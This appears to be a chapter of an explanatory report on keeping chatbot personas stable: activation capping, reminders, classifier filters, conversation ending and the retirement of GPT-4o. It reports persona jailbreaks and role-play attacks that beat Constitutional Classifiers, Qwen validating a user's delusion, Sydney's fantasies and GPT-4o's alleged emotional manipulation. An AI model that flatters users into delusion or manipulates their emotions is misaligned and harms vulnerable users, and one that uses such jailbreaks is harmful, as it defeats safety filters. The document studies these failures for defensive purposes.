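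Accounts of the results differ. Lu and colleagues write that capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary of the same work says roughly 50%. DeepLearning.AI's *Assistants That Assist Consistently* gives figures for each model, which support the lower number:

| Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks | Without capping | With capping | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% |
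| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% |

Even with capping, the jailbreaks succeed far more often than the same questions without a persona. On the log-odds scale used earlier for training, the persona prompts raised Qwen's odds of a harmful answer by at least 4.6 nats, and capping reversed about 2 nats of that increase. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many prompts.

The models kept their scores on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen's mathematics score rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's emotional intelligence score rose from 83.1% to 84.1%. These gains mean little, because the researchers found that just running the models with different software lowered scores by 2–3%. They also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they reported results on,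 which tends to make a method look better than it is.

### A delusion with and without capping

Capping was also tested on drift that occurred without a jailbreak. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that the two of them were developing a new theory of AI minds. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept objecting, and Qwen's projection on the Assistant Axis fell. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." It later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

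Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages with capping. Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously, did not endorse the theory and encouraged healthier behaviour. Because the messages were fixed in advance, the simulated user could not respond to the better answers, whereas a real user might have calmed down or pressed harder. The case resembles a much smaller version of Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT, and it does not show whether capping would still work after a million words.

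### One direction for every language and model

Lu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Language models played the users in the drift experiments, and a study with people might find different patterns. None of the three models tested was a frontier model or was trained for long written reasoning. The researchers also think a single straight direction probably cannot capture everything about the Assistant.

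Later work has partly confirmed the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it in Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions, and their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original. They also built axes for 30 other languages, whose similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web.

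The English threshold did not transfer to the other 30 languages. In every one, the model's default replies were below the threshold on average, so capping would alter even ordinary answers, especially in the languages with the least text. Yoo and colleagues did not test capping in these languages, so its effect on answer quality is unknown.

The direction transferred between languages better than the threshold did. On a jailbreak that asks the model to play a harmful character, tested in nine languages, steering towards the Assistant cut harmful answers from 51% to 23%. At that strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. Steering away from the Assistant produced more harmful answers with a language's own axis than with the English one, by about 2 percentage points. Yoo and colleagues translated their prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't have anyone check the results,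 so translation errors may account for some of the differences between languages.

Other researchers treat the axis more cautiously. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction to measure role play, without treating it as the one true direction of the Assistant. *Activation Flow* (2026) lists more general doubts about steering. A vector that changes a behaviour can be poor at detecting it, steering can push activations to points that almost no prompt would produce, and concepts may lie on curved surfaces instead of straight lines. Different vectors can also have nearly the same effect on behaviour, so successful steering does not prove that the model represents the trait with that vector.

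Larger models may also resist steering. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* says that Llama 3.3 70B can sometimes correct itself partway through a reply, returning to the question after steering has taken it off topic. The post argues that developers should expect this ability to grow and should not rely on steering for safety. Capping worked well on the same model, perhaps because it moves the model towards its usual persona and so leaves less to correct. It is not known whether this would hold in a much larger model.

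*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* extended steering to written reasoning. It applied caps and floors to every token a model wrote while reasoning, to reduce reward hacking.

Lu and colleagues said that using capping in products was an open challenge. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia have released a research demo in which visitors can chat with an ordinary model and a capped one and watch each model's position on the Assistant Axis.

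## Suppressing a mode without retraining: instructions, filters and withdrawal

Activation capping requires access to a model's activations at every token. When a mode appears in a chatbot that millions of people already use, developers usually start with methods that work outside the network. They can change the text given to the model, block some of its output, end the conversation or stop offering the model.

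### Instructions and reminders

Adding a line to the system prompt is the fastest of these measures because it applies to every new conversation as soon as the developer saves it. This let OpenAI reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight and forbid talk of goblins in Codex without waiting for a new model. The line makes some characters and subjects less probable, but the mode is still in the weights.

An instruction can also backfire because it has to mention what it forbids. Some of the inoculated models described earlier adopted a Hitler persona even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. More often, an instruction loses influence as the conversation gets longer. Developers can repeat it, and Leins and colleagues tested what a reminder should contain and when to send it, using models that played a student with ADHD.

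Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the simulated student. After every fourth turn, judge models rated 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, for a total score between 0 and 54. Some conversations received reminders on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, software sent a reminder only when the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its value after turn 4.

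| Reminder | Timing | Score after turn 4 | Score after turn 28 | Cut in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviours to correct | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

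Sending reminders only after drift had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The typical conversation also received more general reminders, four or five instead of three. Leins and colleagues suggest that the drift-based method reacts too late, because the score has to fall before the software sends a reminder.

The effect of the reminders also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points over each interval without a reminder and barely changed over each interval with one. The intervals without reminders include the steep early decline, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast.

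The 87% figure covers only the period after turn 8. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions and by 19.9 points without reminders, so the decline was about 61% smaller with the instructions. The model that wrote the instructions used the same 18 items that the judges rated, so the instructions may have raised the student's score partly by targeting the questionnaire.

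These reminders kept a model in an unusual character. A developer who wants to suppress a mode usually wants the model to return to the Assistant instead. This should take less effort if the Assistant is itself an attractor, but the experiment did not test that. Specific instructions also require someone to know which behaviours to look for.

### When an agent loses its instructions

An instruction works only while the software keeps sending it to the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reconstructs a case from February 2026 in which an agent called Paul, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran continuously as a personal assistant, stopped answering as Paul. When its user greeted it on the chat service Discord, it referred to Paul as someone else and said it had no direct access to Discord.

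The software caused the failure by adding Paul's description to the system prompt when a session began but leaving it out whenever the session resumed. In one logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. The first hypothesis had been that the persona was gradually displaced by many exchanges involving the "heartbeat", an automatic message that regularly told the agent to check whether anything needed doing. But the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the description in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

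Fraile Navarro then ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a human message. When the software sent the description on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the description only on the first turn, 37 of 40 failed. In the failed sessions, the agent answered as if the message were another heartbeat, did not recognise that it was on Discord, or treated Paul as a third party. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and adding heartbeats did not raise the failure rate, which is evidence against the persona fading gradually.

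The conversation history still made a difference. When a human exchange full of references to the persona replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else, even without the description. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all 10 sessions.

The original agent had seemed to recover after its user contradicted it. In the experiments, the same contradiction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 cases. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered whom they were talking to. One answered as Paul and the rest answered as Claude, though some mentioned Paul as a name or label. All 17 agents that had kept the description answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar result, with 0 of the 18 and 15 of the 17 answering as Paul.

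This is more evidence that Claude's default character is an attractor, though it comes from one model and one software set-up. If a mode comes from the system prompt, removing the prompt may be enough to end it. But a prohibition that a developer had added the same way would also have disappeared on the second turn, and nothing in the visible conversation would have shown it. The maintainers have since changed the software to resend the description on every turn by default.

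### Filters on what goes in and out

A filter blocks some of a chatbot's output without changing how the chatbot behaves. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. To build them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden content. This list is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category, and the team trained two classifiers on them.

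One classifier reads the user's message. The other reads the chatbot's reply as it appears and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude alone, and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with the classifiers. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

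The classifiers then withstood five days of a public challenge in February 2025. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across the questions. Role play was among the most successful strategies, so a persona can still help an attacker even when a separate model does the checking.

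For the next version, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a classifier to judge each reply together with the request, because attackers had learned to obtain replies that looked innocent in isolation. This cost about 50% more than the earlier pair of classifiers. To save money, the team put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes on only suspicious exchanges. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a fraction f, the average cost is:

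cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. Together, they therefore used about 43% of the computation the second would need to read everything. The final version uses even less, because its first stage is a simple calculation on activations that the chatbot has already computed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to the computation required and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use.

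The improvement in security is less certain than the reduction in cost. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate, we would expect them to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

Developers can change such a filter without retraining the chatbot. They rewrite the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. This takes longer than editing a prompt but doesn't affect the chatbot's other abilities.

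### Why a hostile or flattering tone gets through

These classifiers screen for forbidden information, which insults and extravagant praise don't contain. A jailbreak persona can therefore boast and swear without being blocked, as long as it doesn't explain how to make a weapon. Bing's filters had a similar gap, deleting Sydney's destructive fantasies but not its declarations of love.

Developers could also filter for tone, but tone is harder to judge than content such as instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. "That's a brilliant idea" is flattery only if the idea is bad, so a filter would have to assess the idea. It would also have to recognize when a user, such as a novelist, had asked for a cruel remark.

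False alarms also matter more when the target is rare. A filter might catch 90% of hostile replies and wrongly flag 1% of all others. If one reply in 1,000 is hostile, then out of 100,000 replies the filter would block 90 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the blocked replies would be hostile.

Blocking a flattering answer is a poor remedy because the answer often contains the help the user wanted. Having the model write the answer again would make more sense. If the software also deleted the first version from the transcript, that version could not influence later replies.

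### Ending or redirecting a conversation

Microsoft capped every Bing chat at a fixed number of turns, however well it was going. Anthropic instead let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end chats themselves. They may do so only if a user asks, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a persistently abusive user have failed. Anthropic tells them not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

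Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end conversations mainly in case Claude has a welfare that abusive users could damage. The feature would probably work badly against a model that has drifted, because the persona that has taken over would have to end the conversation. Sydney, for example, showed no sign of ending its conversation with Roose.

After Claude ends a chat, the user can edit an earlier message and continue from there, which may be more useful than the ending itself. The new branch leaves out everything after that message, so someone who recognises a mode can go back to a point before it began.

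OpenAI has tried redirecting conversations to a different model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). A switch replaces the weights within a single turn, but if the new model receives the earlier transcript, the previous replies can still draw it towards the same tone. Some users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed the change and started a petition against it.

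### The retirement of GPT-4o

A developer can also withdraw the personality or model in which a mode appears, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy personality. A developer can do this in a day, but users lose whatever else they liked about it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after they protested. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

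The protesters disputed that figure because ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not select GPT-4o, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign. Two weeks after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, more than thirty people held a vigil outside its headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. The protesters' main petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026.

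*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025 to find out what people thought they had lost. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many objected to losing their choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories.

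*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a larger study that measured the change in mood. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. One was the GPT-5 launch. The other was the companion app Replika's sudden removal of erotic role play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

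The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. Some wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on Replika's forum and 15% on ChatGPT's also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures come from counting words rather than diagnosing users, and people who post on such forums are probably more attached than most. Some of the negative ChatGPT posts may also have been complaints about the quality of GPT-5's answers.

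### Whether users should be able to keep a mode

De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can give people security and support, so he does not consider it a problem in itself. He worries that it also lets a company's decisions hurt them. On this view, a sudden withdrawal can do harm even if the developer has good reasons for it. An earlier study of Replika, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

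OpenAI had reasons to want to eliminate GPT-4o's manner. Wu notes that OpenAI counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Families had sued the company, and seven lawsuits filed together in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. One member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

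Some critics treat the protests as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 paper on the psychological safety of GPT models, cites a researcher who argued that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But people also protest when they lose a tool that works well, and the reaction is not unique to GPT-4o. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that many ChatGPT users were upset again in November 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5.6.

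The protests are good evidence that people valued GPT-4o's manner but much weaker evidence that it was good for them, since users also tend to rate flattery highly. OpenAI is trying to keep the warmth without the flattery by offering warmth settings, but the people still campaigning evidently don't regard the newer models as a replacement.

Developers can make a model's withdrawal less abrupt. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual rollouts, clear notice and a short period in which both models are available. Before withdrawing GPT-4o in 2026, OpenAI kept it available alongside its successors for six months and gave about two weeks' notice, but people still protested.

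A similar withdrawal took place in China on 15 July 2026, the day new rules against inducing emotional dependence took effect. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, describes how at least two large chatbot platforms removed companion characters that users had created. Some users copied out years of chat, sometimes more than a million Chinese characters, and loaded it into programs on their own computers to try to keep their companions.

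### How a withdrawn persona survives

ChatGPT users have done much the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some were building their own versions of the model before its retirement. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who preserve a companion through updates by writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another company's chatbot. The result may not match the original because it runs on a different model, but the developer that withdrew the persona no longer controls it.

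GPT-4o remained available to programmers through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. OpenAI plans to remove it from the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Some supporters now ask OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Publishing the weights would let anyone download and run the model, so the developer could no longer retire it or control its system prompt and filters.
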